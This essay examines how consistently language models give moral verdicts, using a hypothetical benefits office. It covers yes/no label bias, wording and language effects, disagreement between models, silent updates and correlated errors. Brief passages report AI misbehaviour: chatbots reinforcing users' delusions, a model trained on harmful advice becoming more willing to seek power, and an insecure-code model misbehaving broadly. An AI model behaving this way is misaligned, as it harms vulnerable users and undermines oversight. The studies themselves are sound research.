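When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed 91 percentage points less support for an act if supporting it meant saying "yes" rather than "no". About 70 of those points came from a preference for the word "no" and 21 from a preference for whichever answer came last. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what it was asked about.

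GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. It had almost no bias in the ordinary yes-or-no test, but with neutral labels and no extended reasoning it favoured whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this bias in the ordinary test. A tester who only reversed the question would therefore have passed Luna and failed Sonnet 4.5.

All 23 set-ups had at least one measurable bias of this kind, and newer models weren't consistently less biased. Extended reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's bias and left Claude Opus 5 with only small biases, but it didn't help every model equally. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it strongly favored one side.

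Each model's underlying view was fairly steady. Huang also asked the models to rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 different forms. The score for a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, far less than the worst yes-or-no biases. So a model may lean steadily towards waiving Joseph's debt and still refuse him because of how the office asks the question. But Huang's results cover only changes to the question, and don't show that the lean would hold if Joseph's letter were reworded.

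### When the user has a view

People often ask for advice over several messages, and they may already have an opinion. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 such conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini models, covering 200 dilemmas. The simulated user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an act and one against, and asked what to do. Another model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

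Chat about the weather had no effect, which fits Lazar's finding that newer models ignore distracting details. Relevant new facts moved the average score by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas. For example, a user advised to expose unethical practices at a resort might reply that there was no WiFi and he was leaving in two hours. The models were therefore not staying consistent by ignoring everything, although in riskier dilemmas of the kind an AI agent might face, Claude barely responded to new reasons for acting.

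When the user began by stating an opinion, the GPT and Gemini models' scores moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift. The score for a single case could move by as much as 1.5 points. Some deference is reasonable when people ask about their own lives, but it would be a fault in an office, where Joseph's certainty that he owes nothing shouldn't help him.

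The order of the reasons mattered more. Swapping the reasons for and against reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model, and splitting them over two messages did so in 10% to 24%. When they were split, the later ones counted for more. A person might also infer something from the order, since a friend who adds "but it would hurt my sister" may be signalling what worries her most. More importantly, Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation only once. They acknowledge in footnotes that a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, so an unknown share of the reversals would have happened without any change in order.

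### What ten pairs can show

The most reassuring result on rewording comes from Madur's test of five newer models. The test included ten scenarios, each worded two ways, and every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine scenarios, with or without extended reasoning.

Ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often a model changes its verdict. A model that did so on 24.3% of all such pairs, the rate van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for changes in point of view, would still match on all ten about 6% of the time and on at least nine about 26% of the time. A model with their 7.5% rate for surface edits would match on all ten almost half the time. To measure a rate of 7.5% to within two percentage points, a researcher would need about 670 pairs.

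Good results from five models are stronger evidence than good results from one, but less than five times as strong, because all five were tested on the same ten pairs. Those pairs may have been easy. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, and models are least likely to change their verdict when a scenario is reworded if the answer is clear.

Madur also changed details such as race, religion or age in ten further scenarios, with three versions of each. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten, GPT-5.5 on two, and Claude and Gemini on one each. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 also gave only one each. An office would want no inconsistent verdicts, and evidence that this held over thousands of files.

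### Repairing an unsteady judge

The simplest remedy for poor repeat stability is to ask many times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a model would waive Joseph's debt in 70% of runs. If the office runs his file once and an identical file once, the two verdicts will differ 42% of the time. If it runs each file 21 times and follows the majority, they will differ only about 5% of the time. The method helps less when the model is close to evenly split. If the model would waive the debt in 55% of runs, taking the majority of 21 runs reduces the chance of different verdicts only from about 50% to about 44%.

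A majority vote over repeated runs can't correct a model's sensitivity to wording and may make it worse. Suppose a model waives a debt in 90% of runs when the claimant's letter is fluent and in 10% when a letter making the same case is clumsy. With one run each, the two claimants get different verdicts 82% of the time. With a majority vote over 21 runs each, they almost always get different verdicts, in favor of the fluent writer.

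Putting every case to the model with the same instructions, labels and order also prevents Marta and Joseph from getting different answers because of differences in how the question was put. But any bias in the form of the question will affect every claimant. An office that chose a yes-or-no form for a model like Sonnet 4.5 might consistently refuse nearly all its claimants.

A fixed question does not standardise the letters either. The office could first have a model rewrite each letter in a neutral style, but a summary can make one side's case look stronger. In the legal test, the three models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time and with the courts about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the five-paragraph summaries may have favoured one side.

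The office could instead average over several wordings. Huang's method does this for yes-or-no questions. Let p₁ be the share of runs in which the model supports a waiver when "yes" means waive, and p₂ the share when "no" means waive. Then

lean towards waiving = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.9, the lean is 0.1, slightly in Joseph's favour, although the model would have refused him four times in five on the first form alone. A tendency to answer "no" lowers p₁ and raises p₂, so it cancels out if it is equally strong in both forms.

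Huang's other solution is to drop the fixed answers. The model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records which option it chose. When two different models did the recording, they agreed on 99.3% of the decisions and never recorded opposite ones. In the typical set-up, the decisions correlated with the numerical ratings at 0.87. Agreement was poor on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form replies, probably because the Reddit posts came with no instructions, whereas Huang's models had to choose between two stated courses of action.

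Averaging over versions of Joseph's letter is harder. It cancels only the effects of wording that varies between versions, so a defensive sentence that appears in all of them will count against him every time. Someone also has to decide which versions are equivalent. Averaging first-person and third-person accounts assumes that the difference is irrelevant, and averaging "should I?" with "is it permissible?" combines answers to two different questions. Whoever defines the distance measure proposed by Dwork and her colleagues has to make the same moral choices.

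Variation can also be a warning. Elkins and Chun recommend comparing a model's answers across several framings before anyone relies on them, and the National Law Review article recommends repeated runs and human review. An office could accept the verdicts that stay the same and send the rest to an official. Most of those would be close cases, however, where people's own verdicts are also least stable.

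## Whether different models and versions agree

Suppose Marta's benefits office buys one company's model and Joseph's office buys another's. Each model gives the same verdict every time it is run on a case, however the claimant words the letter. But Marta's office waives her debt and Joseph's collects his, though their cases are alike. Premise 3, that a machine could treat like cases alike more fully than people do, would be true of each model but not of the two offices together. A single office could also treat the two cases differently if it updated its model between the decisions. A language model, like a fixed formula, ends disagreement only if every office uses the same one and nobody changes it.

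### Keep the contract or break it

In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) tested models on the old legal question of whether it is wrong to break a contract for a better offer if you could pay the other side enough to leave it no worse off and still come out ahead. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a duty to keep a contract meant only that you must pay damages if you don't, and on this view the breach is not wrong. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin replies that a deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that damages alone can't repair.

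Five leading models of 2025 gave 158,388 pieces of advice. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. Every model correctly calculated that breach starts to pay at about $2,001, so errors in arithmetic don't explain the gap. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, suggests that the models may have different "normative guardrails".

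Telling each model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. These shifts brought Claude and Gemini closer together, but a shared instruction that moves two models in opposite directions could just as easily drive them apart.

The models did resemble people in one respect. People are more willing to break a contract if it has a clause fixing the compensation for a breach in advance, perhaps because they read the clause as permission. Such a clause also raised the models' rate of recommending breach, by 8.9 points on average.

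The huge number of answers makes these percentages precise, but they all concern one kind of question, which lawyers and philosophers have debated for over a century. The gap may be much smaller on other kinds of questions.

### Similar priorities, different verdicts

Other researchers have compared models across a wider range of misdeeds, using moral foundations theory. This theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, sorts moral judgments by the concern they rest on: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In a fairness scene, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

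Models from the same developer tended to resemble one another. Models differed mainly in how harshly they judged violations of loyalty, and OpenAI's were especially lenient. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly and other violations more leniently.

*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a 2026 conference paper by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, seems to contradict this. They gave six models 90 scenes of the same kind, five times each, and found "mostly stable" moral profiles within and across models. On a measure of repeat stability where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.51. All five rounds took place within five hours, so they can't show whether a profile lasts for months.

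The two results are compatible because models can rank misdeeds similarly and still differ in how severely they rate them. Kirgis also found that models rank kinds of misdeed in roughly the same order as people do. In Oliver and colleagues' data, the average rating was 2.69 for DeepSeek V3 and 2.10 for Gemini, a difference that would be called level noise among human judges. If an office refused a waiver whenever a model rated the claimant's conduct above 2.4, many claimants would be refused based on DeepSeek's ratings but granted a waiver based on Gemini's, even if both models ranked the claimants in the same order.

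The models also show some pattern noise. Claude was harsher than Gemini overall, with an average of 2.26, but milder on loyalty, at 1.19 against Gemini's 1.42. The difference is small, but across all six models the combination of model and concern had a statistically significant effect on how severely they judged.

A stable profile is also not enough to predict what a model will advise, because rating how wrong an act is differs from deciding whether to do it when there is something to gain. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study of two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, whose answers were reasonably consistent within each of two moral questionnaires. But the values they endorsed in the abstract explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete scenes, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

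How often models disagree also depends on how hard the cases are. The five models in Madur's test were unanimous on most scenarios. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models judged 1,000 Reddit quarrels and then debated any they disagreed about. Most pairs of verdicts matched at once. However, GPT-4.1 blamed only the other person in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 55% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. GPT-4.1 must therefore have disagreed with each of them on at least 23% of the posts. (Some of those disagreements may have been over whether to blame the other person or no one, which makes no difference to the person who wrote the post.)

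Leading models may be more alike in their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the moral grounds that people and models select for their verdicts. The leading models' choices overlapped much more with one another's than with people's. This overlap is reassuring about agreement between models, but it also raises the risk that they share the same errors.

### New releases

Upgrading to a new model may change the moral judgments an office gets, and there are signs that models from the same company change in a consistent direction. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* reports that, for almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average and put less weight on loyalty and authority. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on choices between keeping and breaking a moral rule.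 Newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to favour keeping the rule more strongly than older ones.

The stronger preference for rules appeared in bare scenarios. When the researchers added good consequences, an emotional appeal or a personal relationship, most models moved towards breaking the rule. The finding therefore need not conflict with the *JusticeAxis* results, in which recent models usually came close to courts that had weighed the circumstances.

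*The Moving Target* analyzes 36,000 answers to trustworthiness tests from three successive generations of four families of downloadable models. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would produce. A certificate for one version is therefore weak evidence about its successor. M. Z. Naser (2026) tracks moral values directly across the released versions of 14 models in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*.

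### A new model under an old name

Companies can alter a model without renaming it, so users may not know that it has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

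A later case is closer to ethics. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied long conversations with a simulated user who was, for example, manic or convinced of a conspiracy. A grading model counted harmful replies, such as ones that reinforced a delusion, and helpful ones, such as ones that pushed back. In August 2025, the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI offered to programmers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, the model offered under the same name showed more helpful behaviour than harmful.

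Different teams ran the two tests, with only 14 opening prompts. But ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, so a difference in method is an unlikely explanation. The name also ended in "latest", which means the model may change without notice of when or how. The version for programmers could also differ from the public website on the same date. ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often on the website, so an office that tested one version and used the other could be badly misled.

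To detect such changes, an office needs to know how much a model's answers vary when the model has not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows the method laboratories use to check a scale. He first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then changes the model by a known amount and checks whether the test detects the change. To make these changes, he trains two small models on medical advice and varies how much of it is subtly harmful.

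With 30 questions, each worded six ways, the test could detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a steady model and 6 to 11 in noisier ones. Qwen3.5-9B seemed unaffected by training on advice that was three-quarters harmful, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the share of answers in which it declined to seek extra resources or power for itself fell by 30 percentage points. An office that tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore get different judgments even though the model hasn't been updated. Reasoning can also affect the verdicts of models that weren't trained on harmful advice. In Madur's test, extended reasoning changed 1% of the verdicts from Claude and Gemini, but 9% of those from a Qwen model much larger than Qwen3.5-9B.

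A benefits office could apply Kaplan's method to its old files. Suppose it runs 1,000 of them through its current model twice and 40 verdicts differ. It then runs them through the updated model, and 90 verdicts differ from those of the first run. About 50 of those changes are probably due to the update. The office has to compare the verdicts file by file, because 45 new waivers and 45 new refusals would leave its approval rate unchanged. The office can't learn from this comparison whether the new verdicts are better.

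### When a court changes its mind

Courts change their rulings too. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against gay sex and overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which had upheld a similar law in 1986. People in similar positions therefore got different answers in 1986 and 2003, just as claimants might before and after a model update. But the majority said that *Bowers* had been wrong from the start and explained why, and the dissenters published their objections. Lawyers could find out what had changed, argue about it and rely on the new reasons in later cases.

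If a model changes but keeps its name, Joseph may never learn that a claimant with the same story got a waiver a week later. An announcement from the company wouldn't fully solve this, because the company may not know which verdicts have changed. Kaplan describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated questions. A model's verdict on benefit debts can change because of training unrelated to debt, whereas a court that overrules itself has at least decided to change the rule.

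The office could do some of what a court does. Before adopting an update, it could publish the kinds of case in which the result would change, ask officials whether there is a good reason for the change, and reopen old cases if so. It could also keep its own copy of a downloadable model to prevent unexpected changes, but it would also be keeping that model's mistakes.

### The same story in Chinese

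An office that uses one unchanging model can still treat claimants differently depending on the language they write in. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested 13 models on 847 English stories from Reddit and 1,048 Chinese stories, presenting each story in both languages. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

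On average, the models were more lenient in Chinese. To find out why, Li and colleagues had nine of the models reason in a different language from the story's, for example by giving a model an English story and telling it to reason in Chinese. For the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of people blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the story's language. Having a model always reason in the same language might therefore help an office get more consistent judgments, but some models didn't comply when told to reason in English about a Chinese story.

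The researchers then described each model's judgments with a formula:

log(chance of blame ÷ chance of no blame) = severity + weighted sum of the moral concerns in the story.

The order of the weights, which shows which concerns most affect a model's verdicts, stayed much the same across languages, with an average correlation of 0.88, but the severity term changed. If severity is 0 in English and −0.5 in Chinese, a story whose concerns add up to 0.3 has a 57% chance of blame in English and 45% in Chinese, so the more likely verdict changes. For a story whose concerns add up to 2, the chance falls only from 88% to 82%.

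Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their priorities and apply them more leniently, but that can't be the whole explanation. Changing either language moved Claude Sonnet 4's overall rate of blame by less than 3 points, yet its verdict varied with the language in as many as 19% of the stories in one set. If only severity had changed, nearly all of those verdicts would have moved in the same direction and the overall rate would have shifted much further, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. Some of them may come from translation or ordinary variation between runs, but a model can clearly keep its broad priorities while many of its individual verdicts change. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise reports that models draw on the same broad concerns in every language but emphasize them differently.

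Bilingual people also tend to judge differently in a foreign language, so models may have learned this from human writing. Li and colleagues point out that some users may want advice that fits local norms. But a benefits office applies one law to everyone, so a claimant who writes in Chinese should get the same answer that Joseph would get in English.

### Error, opinion or design

If a question has one right answer, two models that disagree can't both be right. If the contract question has one, GPT-5's and Claude's error rates must add up to at least 96%. In Posner and Saran's test on which state's law governs an accident, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes, so any model that disagreed with them was wrong.

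No statute or experiment will show whether breaking a profitable contract is wrong. Holmes and Shiffrin each had serious reasons for their views, and two models that reflect those views might both give defensible advice. This is little help to Joseph, because even if waiving and collecting were both reasonable, he could still complain, like Marmor's second robber, that someone just like him got the better outcome.

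Developers' choices probably explain part of the disagreement. Kirgis thinks the similarity between models from the same company fits this explanation, but he can't tell from his data where in training the differences arise. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, 2025) traces how models acquire values in the later stages of training, and presents the results as a guide to choosing data and training methods. Outside pressure can also lead companies to change how their models behave. After a public backlash and lawsuits over chatbots that reinforced users' delusions, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour on the public website as ChatGPT-4o.

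Training can produce differences between models that nobody intended. Kirgis suggests, for instance, that models may give loyalty little weight because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately reward. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI ever decided how its model should judge breach of contract. Tracing a verdict to a developer's choice also doesn't settle whether the verdict is right, since that choice can be reasonable or mistaken, like anyone else's.

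Rizner and Krzus want lawyers to disclose which models and prompts they use and to check important advice on several systems. They also suggest that the parties to a contract agree in advance on a "model of record", so that neither can later pick the model that favours it. Marta and Joseph signed no such agreement, and their offices may have chosen their models on price. To guarantee them the same answer, someone would have to choose one model, version and set of instructions for every office. That person would also be deciding whose answer to a disputed moral question all claimants get.

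## What follows when one judge decides every case

If the agency uses one model in every benefits office and never changes it, Marta and Joseph will get the same answer. If that answer is wrong, every claimant in their position will get the same wrong answer. According to Premise 4, worse errors or a worse fit between verdict and case would not cancel the gain from consistency. A single model could be as accurate as the officials it replaces and still cause a problem they did not, because its errors all fall on the same kinds of case.

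### Errors that don't cancel

Correlated error is the tendency of several judges to be wrong on the same cases in the same way. Suppose a court asks n judges to sentence each defendant on paper, and then imposes the average. Each judge's error has a standard deviation of σ across many cases, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

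variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If 100 judges make independent errors with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 months, the average of their judgments has a standard deviation of 1 month. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of about 7 months, and adding more judges hardly lowers it. If the judges are 100 copies of one model, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation stays at 10 months.

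Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts. If every judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. Eleven copies of one model are still right only 70% of the time. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, larger groups do worse. If seven in ten officials would wrongly waive Rosa's debt, a majority of eleven independent officials would get her case right only about 8% of the time.

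People's errors are correlated too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Another example is Goldberg's 29 psychologists, who all worked from the same questionnaire scores. Averaging their ratings raised the correlation with the diagnoses only from 0.28 to 0.35, but would have raised it to about 0.84 if their errors had been independent. Replacing officials with one model therefore raises the correlation between errors to 1 from a level probably well above 0.

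Correlation also matters when nobody combines the verdicts, if one person faces several judges in turn.

### One claimant, three panels

Suppose 1,000 faultless claimants each put the same request to three panels and need only one panel to agree. Each panel wrongly refuses 20% of the claimants.

| Panels that wrongly refuse the claimant | Claimants, if the panels err independently | Claimants, if the panels share one model |
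|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |

Both columns contain 600 wrong refusals, so a count of errors can't tell the two systems apart. But independent panels leave 0.8% of the claimants without a waiver, and a shared model leaves 20%. (More claimants also avoid any wrong refusal under the shared model, but that is a small benefit when one approval is enough.)

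Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure how much monoculture concentrates bad outcomes on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the table, this ratio is 20% ÷ 0.8%, or 25.

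Bommasani and colleagues also trained groups of simple programs on credit and census data. Programs trained on the same sample of people generally failed the same individuals more often than programs trained on separate samples of the same population, although error rates were nearly identical. The failures were more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss a person whom every program gets wrong. Building the programs on a shared large model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs, for example, programs built on a shared model failed on the same faces less often than programs trained from scratch.

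Kleinberg and Raghavan identified a different problem in a model where two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must hire the next person on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. A fresh ranking would often give it a better employee, even if the evaluator were slightly less accurate. Each firm still does best individually by choosing the algorithm, but together they can end up with worse employees than if neither had used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. The problem doesn't arise for two benefits offices, because they aren't competing for the same claimants.

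Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, since the runner-up at one firm can be the top remaining candidate at the next. The same reasoning applies to kidneys but not to waivers, because an office can waive every debt or none. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking probably would exclude more people where getting one award doesn't rule out getting another, as with prizes for the best actor. Waivers are like those prizes.

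However, three independent panels also give undeserving claimants three chances. If each panel would wrongly excuse Rosa 20% of the time, at least one of the three would excuse her 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a shared model with the same error rate.

### Arbitrary once or everywhere

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued that what is wrong with such systems is systematic exclusion, and that arbitrariness in itself is not a wrong. They imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The policy is silly and probably bad for business. But an applicant who objects on that ground is claiming that the manager owes it to him to pursue her own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. (Rejecting him because of his race would wrong him, for other reasons.)

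If one company's software applied the shoelace test for most employers, applicants who failed it would lose a large share of their opportunities. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. The software might pass the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups while repeatedly misjudging the same individuals. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) likewise object to arrangements in which the same people lose out in many different allocations.

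The first half of this argument doesn't apply to the benefits office. Creel and Hellman limit it to fields without set criteria, and accept that other rights can make arbitrariness matter. Joseph is entitled to have the official apply the legal test to him. She would wrong him by refusing him benefits because of his shoelaces, even if no other official did the same.

The second half applies only in part. A uniform refusal is unjust only if the refusal itself is unjustified. Bommasani and colleagues point out that every law firm can properly reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam, and if Rosa deserves to be refused, three refusals don't wrong her. Many cases are also decided only once. If Joseph has one debt and no appeal, a 20% risk of error from a model is no worse for him than a 20% risk from an official.

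Moral verdicts can exclude people in another way, though. Suppose that after his refusal Joseph asks a charity, a lawyer and a chatbot whether the office treated him unfairly, and all three rely on the model that refused him. They may all tell him that he was at fault. He then loses the $2,400 and never hears the argument he could have used to challenge the decision.

### How alike models' errors are

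Offices that use several models may still have this problem, because different models' errors appear to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if the models came from different companies.

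Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job and rightly excluded.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. However, this measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief.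 All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

The choice of baseline affects Kim and colleagues' results too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers, allowing for some questions being harder than others. On the first set, most of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the second, some remained and seemed to depend on who had developed the models.

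Two models will be wrong together more often if some questions are harder than others for both. Suppose each model is right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 9% of them. But if each model gets 95% right on the easy half of the questions and 45% right on the hard half, both will be wrong on about 15% of all questions, even if neither influences the other and they share no particular flaw.

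Jo and colleagues also found that the result depends on which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, their method attributed shared mistakes to hard questions, because the analysis included no other company's models that got those questions right. The similarity among OpenAI's models appeared only as they added models from other companies.

A claimant with a hard case faces the same risk of two wrong refusals whether the file is simply difficult or the models share a flaw. The cause does affect the remedy, because an official can correct errors from a flaw that only the models have, but may also get a difficult file wrong.

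In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety, even within one model.

All of these studies concern factual questions, predictions or ratings of job applicants. None measures correlated error in moral verdicts, which would require right answers that everyone accepts. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) come closer in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, where they gave GPT-4o-mini questions from international surveys about whether various acts can be justified, in the surveys' original languages. In almost every language, the model's answers firmly condemned claiming benefits without entitlement, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes. Its answers were harsher than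 those of the people surveyed and varied much less from country to country. On political violence, its answers were generally more lenient than people's and varied more.

Opinion surveys don't establish what is right, so the harshness may not be an error. But if it is one, a claimant can't avoid it by writing in another language. The study tested only one older model, so it doesn't show whether other models have the same tendency.

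Models can also disagree about contested questions, as they do about profitable breaches of contract, and still share errors elsewhere. Suppose two models decide 100 files. They disagree on 20 about how much hardship should count, and agree on the other 80. In six of those 80, both wrongly treat a confused letter as a sign of dishonesty. If the office sends only the disagreements to an official, the official won't see those six files.

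### An error that one repair can fix

People can find and correct a uniform error more easily than scattered ones. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring. With one algorithm, the results follow directly from its ranking, whereas with many they depend on how the rankings interact.

A single model also decides far more cases than any one office, which makes bias easier to detect. A typical Social Security office receives about 211 waiver requests in two years. Suppose half come with clumsy letters, and the office's approval rate is 10 percentage points lower for those than for requests with fluent letters. Even among offices with no such bias, about one in nine would show a gap that large by chance. If a single model with the same bias decided all 176,000 requests, the gap would be clear evidence of bias, because chance would rarely produce one of even half a point.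 The agency could also give the model the same case twice, once with a clumsy letter and once with a fluent one. Fixing the model once would then protect every later claimant, and the agency could rerun the old files to find the people it had wrongly refused.

But someone first has to suspect an error, and people often suspect one because verdicts differ. If one model refuses a waiver to both Marta and Joseph, neither will see the other get one and suspect a mistake.

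Testing also works better for some errors than for others. Rewriting a letter can reveal that a model is sensitive to grammar, which nearly everyone would count as a fault. This kind of test can't show that the model gives hardship too little weight, because how much weight hardship deserves is a moral question. People may also leave an error in place after finding it, as they did with the crack cocaine ratio in the federal sentencing tables.

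Diversity can help people learn, too. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a choice between two options with unknown success rates, in which everyone picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people may stop trying it and never discover their mistake. Separate groups that didn't share their records were more likely, taken together, to identify the better option. Courts learn in a somewhat similar way. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a Slaw column on judges who draft with AI, argues that the common law develops because different judges reason differently. A higher court can compare their reasons and adopt the best, but it has less to compare if every judgment comes from one model.

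### Several models, a lottery or an appeal

The simplest proposal, giving different offices different models, brings back the inconsistency the agency wanted to remove. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) warns that choosing among equally good models can lead to different outcomes for similar cases.

The agency could instead run every file through several models and combine their verdicts by a fixed rule. Its decisions would be just as consistent, since the same combination would decide every case. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did better than either one ordinary algorithm or many separate ones. The benefit shrinks as the models' errors become more correlated. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 10 months, averaging three models lowers it to 5.8 months when their errors are independent,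 but only to 9.2 months when the errors correlate at 0.77. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many equally accurate models are possible in theory, but that ordinary training often fails to produce that variety unless developers aim for it.

The rule for combining the models' results also matters. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends giving each prisoner the lowest risk score among several similarly accurate models. The equivalent rule for waivers would be to grant one if any model would. The table compares some of the options, assuming that each model or official wrongly decides 20% of cases where the claimant was at fault and 20% of cases where the claimant wasn't, and that every claimant who is refused a waiver appeals.

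| Procedure | Faultless claimants refused | Claimants at fault who get a waiver |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 20% | 20% |
| Three independent models, any one can grant | 0.8% | 49% |
| Three independent models, majority decides | 10% | 10% |
| Three models with errors correlated at 0.77, majority decides | 18% | 18% |
| One model, then appeal to an independent official | 4% | 36% |

(The fourth row assumes that in 77% of cases something the models share settles all three verdicts at once, and that in the rest they err independently.)

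Creel and Hellman's remedy is to make decisions less systematic, for example by adding some randomness. This works badly as a general way of correcting errors. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and the agency reverses a random tenth of its verdicts. The reversals will correct about 20 errors and create about 80. They will also, by design, sometimes give Marta and Joseph opposite verdicts.

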